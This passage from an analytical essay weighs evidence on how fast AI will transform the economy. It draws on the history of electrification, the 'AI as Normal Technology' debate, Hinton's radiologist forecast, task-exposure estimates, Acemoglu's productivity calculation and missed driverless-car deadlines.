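A forecaster cannot tell from the J-curve whether an investment will pay off, because two people who spend a year on useless records produce the same initial dip as two who spend it on useful ones. David (2000), writing about computers in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, expected a strong recovery in productivity but warned that nothing guaranteed it and that firms could waste resources on "blind alleys". He also described a common error among enthusiasts, "technological presbyopia", which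 is seeing the distant future clearly but the obstacles just ahead poorly.

### The argument that AI will take decades

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor use electrification to argue that AI's large economic effects will take decades, even if its capabilities improve quickly. Critics can accept some of the argument's premises without accepting the others.

One premise is that people adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts individuals' behaviour to help make decisions about them, such as assessing criminal risk. Most relied on statistical methods that are decades old. They also cite a sepsis detection tool from the medical software company Epic. It did well in the company's own tests, partly because it used information on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, but in hospitals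 it missed two-thirds of cases. Steve Newman's *Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility that less cautious companies or countries will adopt AI first and outcompete the rest, as Uber did when it disregarded taxi laws. That seems more likely for taxis than for hospitals, where regulators and courts can punish a reckless adopter severely. But most office work carries much less risk than either, so this premise cannot support a delay of decades across the whole economy.

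Narayanan and Kapoor's broader premise is that people and organisations change their habits slowly. An obvious objection is that software, unlike a motor, can reach a billion users on the day of its release. They answer that people don't necessarily use a tool just because it is available. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they concede that instant availability has probably made diffusion slightly faster, but say that it mainly makes adoption feel faster, because people must decide about each new tool as soon as they hear of it.

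The survey figures support both sides. About four in ten American workers were using generative AI within four years of ChatGPT's release, which is much faster than electric light reached homes. But it is still used for only about 5 or 6% of working hours. In the FRED Blog's figures, that share has been growing at a rate that would double it every 2.8 years, or about every five years if the endpoint is Harvard's lower figure for August 2026. The electric share of factory drive rose from just under 5% to about 25% between 1899 and 1909, doubling roughly every four years. On this rough comparison, AI's share of working hours is not growing clearly faster than the electric share of factory drive did at a similar level.

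Working hours and horsepower are very different quantities, so the similarity may mean little. David and Wright found an even closer match between how computers spread and how electric motors did, and warned that such matches are usually coincidences. They thought the history of electricity could show why it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but that it gave no indication of how fast computers would spread.

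Competition could also force reluctant firms to adopt AI, although many factories kept their old equipment for years despite competition. Offices have less equipment to scrap than factories did, and new firms can organise themselves around AI from the start. But David noted that a steam engine eventually wears out and its owner has to choose a replacement, while a company's records and procedures can last indefinitely, so wear never forces managers to redesign them. This applies to AI as well. Competition can also spread a technology without making the economy more productive. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this in law, where both sides in a dispute can use AI to produce more work for each other.

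They also argue that AI has to learn from actual use. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, and privacy or trade secrecy can keep the rest from developers, so the learning may have to happen separately in each sector or even each firm. The history of electric motors fits this argument well, since factories discovered the main benefits only after installing them.

The most serious reply to this premise is that capable AI could do the work of its own adoption. Newman suggests that AI might adapt to existing jobs, while earlier technologies required employers to restructure them. In 1905 Detroit Edison lent motors to manufacturers and provided free engineering work to install them, because factories lacked the expertise. OpenAI now sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere for a similar purpose. People who could redesign a factory were always in short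 supply, but a developer could run as many copies of an AI engineer as its computing power allowed. At the wholesaler, such a system could interview the clerks, clean the supplier records and test the new approval rules in days.

An AI could not overrule the auditor or change the law. Narayanan and Kapoor think such obstacles would remain even if AI systems learned to improve themselves, because a better technical design does not remove a limit that lies outside the system. They acknowledge, however, that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves such self-improvement. How long adoption takes therefore depends on how much of the delay comes from a shortage of skilled work, which AI could supply, and how much comes from permission, trust and liability. Nobody has measured this split for the whole economy. Part of the dispute about deployment is also a dispute about future capabilities,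 since an AI that cannot do an engineer's job cannot relieve a shortage of engineers.

Another premise is that benchmarks exaggerate how useful AI is. Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is GPT-4, which reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, although a lawyer's job does not consist of answering exam questions. This evidence is now dated, because METR's longer software tasks resemble real work more closely than an exam does, and models have improved greatly on them. A weaker version of the general point still holds, as Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work showed in November 2026.

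Narayanan and Kapoor argue that automation lowers the value of whatever it automates, and that people then move to tasks machines cannot yet do. They expect much of this work to consist of specifying tasks for AI and supervising it. People moved to new tasks when earlier machines were introduced, but they can do so again only if they stay better than AI at something valuable for long enough to retrain. If AI learned the new tasks as quickly as people did, the transition could be much more abrupt.

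The argument is hard to test because Narayanan and Kapoor chose not to attach probabilities to their predictions. They say the world in 2027 will be "pretty much like the world in 2025". A commenter in the forum discussion *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer* reports that Narayanan would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025–26. That condition has a deadline, but people could disagree about which assistants meet it.

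### Whether electricity is a fair comparison

Forecasters call a set of similar past cases a reference class. Historians chose electricity, computers and the internet as the reference class for AI because all three succeeded. Newman points out that virtual reality, 3D printers and the Segway scooter also attracted great excitement but have mostly failed to catch on so far. Leaving such cases out means assuming that AI will succeed, so the comparison can help forecast when AI will transform the economy but not whether it will.

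The choice of electric motors as the example may also exaggerate how long new technologies take to pay off. David wrote about them to explain why computers had not raised productivity, and a technology that paid off quickly would not have served that purpose. Adding more cases does not solve the problem, because economists disagree about which technologies to include. David and Wright discuss one list that runs from the waterwheel to lasers and the internet, and they doubt that history has been long enough for so many separate revolutions.

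The length of the delay also depends on when one starts counting. The productivity surge came 40 years after the first central power station, but less than ten years after cheap utility power arrived. For AI, a 40-year delay would have ended in 1996 if counted from the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched the field, and would end in 2062 if counted from ChatGPT's release in 2022. If today's models are more like cheap utility power, a surge could come in the early 2030s. The history of electricity does not show which starting point is right for AI.

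AI might also resemble electricity in Britain more than electricity in America, since it arrives in offices that already have computers, networks and digital records. Narayanan and Kapoor draw the opposite conclusion, because they think that earlier software has already delivered the easy gains and that technology does not fix the remaining bottlenecks.

A more basic objection to *AI as Normal Technology* comes from the essay *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, which argues that AI's resemblance to past technologies does not follow from its gradual early effects. This is logically correct, because a technology could start slowly and still have unprecedented effects later. But Narayanan and Kapoor do not rely on resemblance alone. They claim that the causes of past delays still operate, and researchers can check this in individual firms without deciding what kind of technology AI is.

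### What experts expect

The 69-year gap between two forecasts in a 2023 survey of AI researchers is poor evidence about how slowly AI will be deployed. The median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite these dates and write that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the survey defined full automation as the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and it told respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption. The gap may mainly show how much answers change when a question mentions occupations instead of tasks.

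The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* more carefully separates forecasts of what AI can do from forecasts of how it is deployed. Between October 2025 and February 2026, researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The researchers described scenarios for AI capabilities in 2030, asked respondents how likely each was, and then asked for economic forecasts. In the moderate scenario, AI can complete coding tasks that take a person five days and run research laboratories semi-autonomously. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms all software engineers and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, while robots do almost all household and industrial tasks faster than people.

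Economists gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined 61% chance (47% and 14%), compared with 62% from AI experts and 55% from superforecasters, so the groups hardly differed on capability. Yet economists expected growth to stay near its historical trend, with a median forecast of 2.5% a year for 2050. Some explained this by pointing to electricity, cars and personal computers, saying that productivity gains came several decades after widespread use. Others mentioned an ageing population, trade wars or shortages of energy and chips.

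Electrification does not quite fit the first explanation. Productivity surged in the decade after electric drive passed half of factory capacity, so most of the delay came before use was widespread. Electrification is therefore a good reason to expect slow adoption of AI, but a weaker reason to expect another long wait for productivity gains once AI is widely used.

The economists also forecast what would happen if the rapid scenario came true. Their median forecast for annual growth in 2050 was 3.5%, with an 80% interval from 1.0 to 7.0%. That is one percentage point higher than in their main forecast, and the difference would make the American economy about 25% larger in 2050. They expected labour force participation, the share of adults who work or are looking for work, to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050 (80% interval 45.5 to 61%), and attributed roughly half of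 the decline to AI. They also expected the richest tenth of Americans to hold 75% of the country's wealth in 2030 and 80% in 2050.

The growth interval includes both a weaker economy than today's and one that doubles in about ten years, so even economists who agreed to assume extraordinary capabilities were very unsure what those capabilities would do. None of these forecasts has resolved, since the earliest are for 2030. If AI develops more slowly than the rapid scenario describes, nobody will be able to score the forecasts that assume that scenario.

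## Radiologists, and forecasts built from lists of tasks

The best-known wrong forecast about AI and jobs concerns radiologists, doctors who interpret medical images. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made it at a conference in Toronto in autumn 2016. He went straight from predicting what AI would be able to do to advising how many doctors to train. Many later forecasters take the same step more carefully, by listing the tasks in a job and judging which ones a machine could do.

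### What Hinton said

Hinton told the conference that "people should stop training radiologists now". The podcast Data Skeptic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, would do better than radiologists within five years, though "it might be ten years". The first deadline passed in 2021 and the second in the autumn of 2026.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton was an expert on whether AI could read scans, but demand for radiologists also depends on things outside his field. Gans recalls that nobody on stage objected and that he himself found the argument compelling.

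Hinton has since revised the forecast twice. In May 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and now expected radiologists and AI to interpret most images together. In June 2026, in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, he called himself "way early". He said this was because cheaper readings had led to more scans, and because he had based his idea of the job on a former student who only interpreted scans and never talked to people. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but doesn't know whether there will be more or fewer radiologists.

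In that interview, Hinton remembered predicting that radiologists "wouldn't be reading scans anymore", which is a forecast of deployment. But his recorded words in 2016 were about whether AI would read scans better than radiologists.

### How well AI reads scans

AI met the five-year deadline for some single findings. *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues, 2020) compared a Google system with six radiologists on the same mammograms, and the system outperformed all six. In 2026 Knowable Magazine reported that some AI tools interpret images as well as trained radiologists, and sometimes better.

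Diagnosing whatever a scan happens to show is harder. In *Radiology's Last Exam*, Datta and colleagues (2025) gave 50 difficult cases to doctors and general-purpose AI models. Board-certified radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Two months later the same group scored Gemini 3 Pro at 51%. So Hinton's forecast for 2021 was wrong about this broader skill. These results are not a good guide to the end of 2026, because scores are rising so fast.

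Evidence from patients is scarce. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 had a registered prospective trial, which enrols patients and then follows them. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* puts the share in radiology at 0.3%.

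Breast screening is an exception. In Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) ran a trial called MASAI with about 80,000 women. An AI system scored each mammogram for risk, and only the riskiest went to two readers. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found at least as many cancers.

### What happened in hospitals

AI products for radiology have multiplied. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) counts 18 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2016 and 335 in 2025. By September 2026 the agency's list had 1,614 devices, 1,230 of them in radiology. Even Hinton seems to have missed how fast the list was growing, since in June he put the number of approved systems for interpreting scans at about a hundred.

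A long list of products doesn't show how much hospitals use them. Britain has better figures on use because the heads of all its radiology departments answer an annual survey. The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR* reports that 75% of departments used AI in 2025, up from 69% a year earlier. In 58% of departments, AI highlighted features on scans for a radiologist to check, and in 11% it drafted reports. The survey suggests AI is not yet reducing radiologists' workloads overall.

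Meanwhile, the number of radiologists has grown. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*, a Yale study counted 34,328 practising radiologists in the United States in 2010 and 38,306 in 2022, an increase that barely kept up with population growth. The American College of Radiology reports a rise of 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, one of the hospitals most eager to use AI, has increased its staff of radiologists by 55% since 2016, to 400.

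Pay is better evidence of demand than headcount, because training places limit the number of radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that American radiologists earned $571,000 on average in 2025, 9% more than the year before. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days.

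Following Hinton's advice would have made this shortage worse. Radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so ending admissions to training in 2016 would have cut off new entrants from about 2021. The American College of Radiology found that 2.5% of radiologists left the profession in 2022. At that rate, five years without new entrants would have shrunk the workforce by about 12%.

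### Why hospitals still need radiologists

The usual explanation, that radiologists do much more than read scans, cannot by itself account for the growth in their numbers. Gans quotes the writer Deena Mousa, who estimates that diagnosis takes about a third of their time and the rest goes to work such as supervising examinations, advising other doctors and teaching. If AI had taken over all diagnosis, hospitals could have handled the same number of cases with two-thirds as many radiologists. American caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, according to Fortune (2026), but hospitals would still have needed only 83% as many radiologists as before. So radiologists must still be doing most of the reading.

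One reason is that most products are narrow. Mousa explains that a typical model looks for one condition in one type of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of models to cover even a modest part of a day's work. The FDA's list fits this description. According to Mesko, it included no device that uses generative AI as of September 2026.

This obstacle is now shrinking. In September the FDA cleared a product that looks for a range of abnormalities on chest X-rays. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes the product as built on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. In June the agency had given "breakthrough" status to software that drafts chest X-ray reports, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026).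 That status speeds up the agency's review but does not allow the company to sell the product.

Mousa also blames a rule requiring developers to get new approval whenever they retrain a model. This rule is looser than it used to be, because a 2022 law lets manufacturers get certain planned changes approved in advance (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026).

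Strong evidence shows that accuracy drops at new sites. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 algorithms that researchers had tested on data from outside the original source. Of these, 81% did worse on the outside data, and 24% did much worse. A hospital therefore can't rely on a developer's test results and has to check the software on its own patients, which takes staff time.

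Even an AI that beats the average radiologist may work best alongside one. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, gave Knowable Magazine the example of an AI that finds 95% of lung nodules while radiologists find 90%. If their mistakes were unrelated, the two together would miss 0.5%. In practice, doctors find it hard to know when to overrule the AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that giving radiologists the predictions of an AI more accurate than most of them did not improve their diagnoses on average.

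Payment and liability rules also protect radiologists' jobs. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurance programmes, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final read. Mousa adds that insurers are reluctant to cover automated diagnosis because one faulty model could harm many patients. These rules would stop hospitals from replacing radiologists even with a perfect AI. Nobody has measured their effect so far, because the technical obstacles have been present at the same time. They can't be the whole explanation, since Britain pays for health care differently and is short of 2,300 radiologists.

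Hinton's own explanation, that cheaper readings lead to more scans, has the weakest support. Caseloads have risen, and Fortune partly credits AI tools that make imaging cheaper and faster. But the American College of Radiology cites an ageing population, advances in technology and unnecessary scans. Where AI has not reduced radiologists' overall work, as in Britain, it can't have made readings much cheaper. Demand could still grow as Hinton describes once AI saves more time.

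Gans compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine, arguing that because their job looked especially vulnerable, its survival should make us more confident about other jobs. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because few workers have a licence that the law requires for the final step of their work. A wholesaler's clerk who books invoices has no such protection, and the wholesaler will not receive more invoices just because booking them has become cheaper.

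### Scoring occupations by their tasks

Researchers have tried to replace intuitions like Hinton's with a systematic method. The American government keeps a database called O*NET, which describes the tasks and skills of hundreds of occupations. A forecaster can score each occupation by how much of its work machines can do, then add up the jobs in the occupations with high scores.

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne made this method famous with *The Future of Employment* (2013). They and a group of machine learning researchers labelled 70 occupations as fully automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model to predict these labels from nine O*NET measures of skills that machines lacked, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. The model estimated the probability that each of 702 occupations was automatable, and those above 70% made up 47% of American employment.

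Newspapers often reported this as a forecast that 47% of jobs would disappear. Frey and Osborne said only that these jobs were potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They explicitly did not estimate how many jobs employers would automate, which also depends on wages, regulation and public resistance. Their 47% is therefore a vague capability forecast, and the growth in American payroll employment from about 136 million in 2013 to about 158 million in 2024 does not prove it wrong.

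Their ranking of occupations is easier to check. Georgieff and Milanez (2021), in *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?*, used a later version of such risk scores for 21 countries. Between 2012 and 2019, employment grew by 6% in high-risk occupations and 18% in low-risk ones, so the scores gave some indication of where jobs would grow more slowly.

The results also depend on whether one scores whole occupations or individual jobs. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) used a survey of what individual workers do. Many people in high-risk occupations spent time on tasks that are hard to automate, such as dealing with colleagues or customers, and the share of American jobs at high risk fell to 9%. Frey and Osborne gave physicians and surgeons, the category that includes radiologists, a 0.4% probability of automation, and gave bookkeeping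 clerks 98%. They were closer to the truth about radiologists than Hinton was, though their score described doctors in general.

### Exposure to language models

In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) applied the method to large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. They called a task exposed if a model could at least halve the time a person needs for it without lowering the quality. People and GPT-4 then rated about 19,000 tasks from O*NET. The ratings separated tasks where a chatbot would be enough from tasks that would need extra software around the model. Booking an invoice would be in the second group, because the model needs access to the ledger.

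Eloundou and colleagues found that about 80% of American workers had at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half. A chatbot alone would speed up about 15% of all tasks, and additional software would raise this to between 47% and 56%. Most of the exposure therefore depended on products that did not yet exist. They gave no dates, and an exposed task could mean a faster worker or a lost job.

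Exposure ratings have predicted which kinds of tasks people use AI for much better than how much they use it. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, compared the ratings with how people use Anthropic's model Claude. About 97% of the use was for tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had rated exposed. But in computer and mathematical occupations, where 94% of tasks were rated exposed, people used Claude substantially for only 33%. These figures leave out other companies' models, so they understate total AI use.

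The evidence on employment is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used American payroll records and found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations showed no such fall. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them, a distinction the exposure ratings do not make. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and found no significant effect on earnings or hours, ruling out average effects larger than about 2%. Both results could be right, since a loss among new entrants hardly changes the average for a whole occupation.

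### Adding the cost of automation

Exposure ratings don't account for whether automation is worth the money. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this for computer vision tasks such as inspecting products. They asked workers how accurate a system would have to be, estimated the cost of building and running one that accurate, and compared that cost with the wages the system would save.

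One example is a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year and spending about 6% of the time checking ingredients by eye. A perfect vision system would save about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to build and maintain. Across the American economy outside farming, tasks that computer vision could do accounted for about 1.6% of wages. Automation would have saved money on tasks that made up only 23% of those wages, or about 0.4% of all wages.

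The 23% describes what was profitable to automate at the time, and Svanberg and colleagues did not forecast that firms would automate that share. They calculated that even if costs halved every year, it would take until 2026 for half of the exposed vision tasks to be worth automating. Their test assumes that each firm needs its own specially trained system. If a supplier sells one system to thousands of bakeries, each bakery's cost is much lower.

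### Acemoglu's estimate of productivity gains

The economist Daron Acemoglu combined these numbers in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) to estimate how much AI would raise American total factor productivity over ten years. The calculation is a multiplication:

productivity gain = exposed share of tasks × share worth automating × labour cost saving × labour's share of costs

Acemoglu took the exposed share, 19.9% when weighted by wages, from Eloundou and colleagues' ratings. The share worth automating, 23%, came from Svanberg and colleagues. Together they mean that AI would affect 4.6% of tasks within the decade. The labour cost saving, 27%, is the average of two experimental results, a 40% reduction in the time people needed for writing tasks and a 14% increase in the number of problems that customer service agents solved per hour. Labour makes up about 53.5% of the cost of the affected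 tasks. The result is

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066,

or 0.66% over ten years, which is less than 0.07% a year. The published inputs do give the published answer. There is a small inconsistency in the 27%, because solving 14% more problems per hour saves only 12% of the time per problem, but correcting it lowers the result only to 0.64%. Acemoglu also thought that the experiments covered unusually easy tasks, and lowered the estimate to 0.53% to allow for harder ones.

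The share worth automating is the deployment input, and the result is proportional to it. The table keeps the other inputs the same.

| Share of exposed tasks worth automating | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.14% |
| 23% (Acemoglu) | 0.66% |
| 50% | 1.4% |
| 80% | 2.3% |
| 100% | 2.9% |

Even complete deployment would therefore add less than 0.3% a year. A gain of about 1% a year requires larger capability inputs as well. For example, if 60% of tasks were exposed, 80% of those were worth automating and automation saved 40% of labour costs, the ten-year gain would be 10.3%. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put other published estimates into the same formula and got gains of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68. That median is about ten times Acemoglu's figure, so the formula can't narrow the forecast much until people agree on the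 inputs.

A more basic objection is that the formula counts only savings on existing tasks. It leaves out new products and faster scientific research, which Acemoglu acknowledged but did not expect to matter much within ten years. The same method applied to electric motors would have counted the coal savings and missed the much larger gains from rearranging the factory. But those gains took decades, so Acemoglu may be right to leave similar ones out of a ten-year forecast.

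Some of the inputs are out of date. The exposure ratings date from 2023, and models have since learned to do software tasks that take people many hours. The 23% figure came from vision systems that a firm had to build for itself. A wholesaler can now send invoices to a general-purpose model and pay for each one. It still has to connect the model to its ledger and check the results, so the total cost of automating the work has fallen less than the price of the model has.

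Harvard's survey figures for August 2026 allow a rough check of Acemoglu's forecast. Workers used generative AI for 5.3% of their working hours and it saved them another 2.1%, so the same tasks would have taken about 7.4% of hours without AI. That is already well above the 4.6% Acemoglu expected after ten years, which suggests his deployment input was too low. The time saved was about 28% of what the tasks would otherwise have taken, close to the 27% he assumed. Multiplying the 2.1% by labour's share of costs gives a productivity gain of about 1.1%, compared with his ten-year forecast of 0.66%. But workers estimated these savings themselves, and time saved raises productivity only if they use it to produce something.

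## Driverless cars, from missed deadlines to paid rides

Between 2012 and 2020, carmakers and technology companies set many dates for driverless cars and missed almost all of them. Like Hinton's forecast about radiologists, these predictions often conflated different achievements. A car may be able to drive itself along a particular route years before any company sells driverless rides, and companies may sell them for years before the rides make up a noticeable share of trips.

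In 2007, six self-driving cars finished a 60-mile course, among other traffic, on a closed air base in California. They were competing in the DARPA Urban Challenge, organised by the US military's research agency. A wave of hype and billions of dollars of investment followed (S&P Global, 2023). Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, 13 years after the contest. Six years later, driverless cars provide roughly 1% of American ride-hailing trips.

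### The deadlines

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, September 2012 | Ordinary people could experience self-driving cars within five years | Selected Phoenix residents got rides from April 2017, with an employee at the wheel |
| Nissan, August 2013 | Several self-driving models on sale by 2020 | Nissan sold only cars that a driver had to supervise |
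| Ford, August 2016 | Cars without steering wheels in a ride-hailing service in 2021 | Argo AI, which was developing Ford's system, shut down in 2022 |
| John Zimmer of Lyft, September 2016 | Self-driving cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years | They provided almost none |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, October 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip by then |
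| General Motors, November 2017 | Driverless rides on a large scale in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022 |
| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for a million rides a day, within two years of the start of production in 2020 | Waymo gave a little over 70,000 rides a day in November 2026 |
| Musk, April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla began selling robotaxi rides in June 2025, with an employee in the car |

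Brin's forecast came closest, mainly because he promised so little. General Motors launched a small paid service about three years late. The forecasts of large numbers were the least accurate. Zimmer expected more than half of Lyft's rides to be self-driving by 2021, but the share across the whole American market is still only about 1%.

All of these forecasters had cars, shares or jobs to sell, so their dates are a poor guide to what well-informed people privately believed. But analysts also later scaled back their forecasts. The research firm IHS Automotive forecast in 2014 that carmakers would sell about 12 million self-driving cars in 2035, and two years later it raised the figure to 21 million. In 2023 its successor, S&P Global Mobility, expected fewer than 6% of light vehicles sold in 2035 to have any "Level 4" functions, or under six million vehicles at current sales. A Level 4 car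 needs no human help, though it may work only in certain places or conditions. The experts surveyed for McKinsey's *Where to next?* pushed back their date for city trials of privately owned Level 4 cars from 2030 to 2032.

### The 2016 forecasting tournament

Forecasters with nothing to sell sometimes expected too little. In 2016 the Wharton School and the forecasting company Good Judgment ran a public tournament on electric and self-driving vehicles, with 13 questions and 1,530 participants. Kapoor and MacDuffie (2017), in *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge*, reported the results. (This is Rahul Kapoor, a management scholar, not the co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*.)

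Four questions were about self-driving cars. For almost six weeks, participants thought it unlikely that any state would pass a law in 2016 allowing such cars on public roads, but California's governor signed one that September. They did not expect Tesla's driver-assistance system to be able to take motorway exits before 2017, but Tesla released the feature on 21 September 2016. They correctly predicted that no Uber self-driving car would have an accident with a member of the public on board before 2017. They also came to doubt, correctly, that Google would announce public tests by the end of 2016; it announced them in April 2017. Kapoor and MacDuffie concluded that three of the four outcomes suggested significant progress.

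This is weak evidence against the story that everyone always expected too much. The questions covered five months at most, and none was about when a company would sell rides without a driver. Tesla's feature still needed a driver's supervision, and each Uber car had two employees in the front seats. Companies can pass many milestones like these and still be years away from a driverless service.

The same tournament had a clearer case of a deployment forecast that was too low. At the end of 2016, participants gave only a 7% chance that China's electric vehicle sales for the year would reach 500,000, but sales reached 507,000.

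### How many miles show that a car is safe

A good demonstration is weak evidence about when a service will start, because safety depends mostly on rare events that a demonstration is unlikely to include. Suppose a car completes a 20-mile route 100 times without a serious crash. If the true rate is r serious crashes per mile and crashes are independent, the chance of driving n miles without one is about e^(−rn). To rule out a rate of r with 95% confidence, this chance has to be 5% or less, so the company needs

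n = ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r.

After 2,000 miles without a crash, the company can rule out only rates worse than one crash every 670 miles or so.

Human drivers are thousands of times better than that. Waymo compares its driverless cars with average human drivers covering the same distance in the same cities. Over 271 million miles through June 2026, it counted 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than it would expect from human drivers, a reduction of 95%. These figures imply about 3 such crashes for Waymo and 58 for human drivers, or one about every 4.7 million miles for human drivers. A new company would therefore need to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that its cars were at least as safe as human drivers.

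Deaths are rarer still. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made this calculation well known in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a company would need 275 million miles without a death to show that its cars were as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. If the cars were only 20% safer than human drivers, they would need roughly 5 billion miles to distinguish the difference from chance. These figures are too low, because some of the earlier miles stop counting after a major change to the software.

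Waymo's cars have had three serious crashes in 271 million miles. If the comparison with human drivers is fair, we can be 95% confident that Waymo's true rate of serious crashes is at least 87% below the human rate. We can be much less sure about deaths, because human drivers at RAND's rate would cause only about three over that distance.

The company made the comparison itself, but an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reached a similar result. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the study covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Quartz (2026) notes that analysts consider Waymo's data limited because the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped.

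Crashes may also be less independent than the formula assumes, because every car in a fleet runs the same software. In December 2023 two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck, which was being towed at an odd angle, within minutes of each other. Waymo recalled its whole fleet's software two months later.

The need for such reliability makes it harder to say whether the carmakers misjudged capability or deployment. In 2019 no company had a car that could drive millions of miles around a city without a serious mistake, so much of the error was about capability, although people often cite driverless cars as a technology that worked long before anyone deployed it. A 50% chance of success, the standard behind METR's time horizons, would be useless in a taxi. The building supplies wholesaler can tolerate far more mistakes, because a clerk can correct a misread invoice the next day.

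### One city at a time

A company with a safe car still has to prepare for each new city. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes an expansion process that includes trials on closed courses, followed by phased testing on public roads. The World Economic Forum (2025) blamed the slow spread of robotaxis on the high costs of software development, infrastructure and scaling, and expected large numbers of robotaxis in 40 to 80 cities worldwide by 2035.

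Preparation seems to be getting faster. Waymo opened its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By November it had 15. Denver gets plenty of snow, which some forecasters had expected to confine driverless cars to warm cities for a long time.

Waymo gave about 10,000 paid rides a week in mid-2023, 100,000 in August 2024 and 250,000 in April 2025. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million a week, according to Fortune. Weekly rides grew 2.5-fold in the eight months to April 2025, then took up to 19 months to double.

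Growth looks faster if we count miles. Waymo's cars had driven 96 million driverless miles through June 2025 (Tangermann, *New Data Shows Waymos Are So Safe That It’s Almost Comical*) and 127 million through September (CleanTechnica, *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2025), or about 31 million in three months. They drove about 50 million in the second quarter of 2026, based on Waymo's totals for March and June, although these also include Atlanta. At that pace, quarterly miles would almost double every year.

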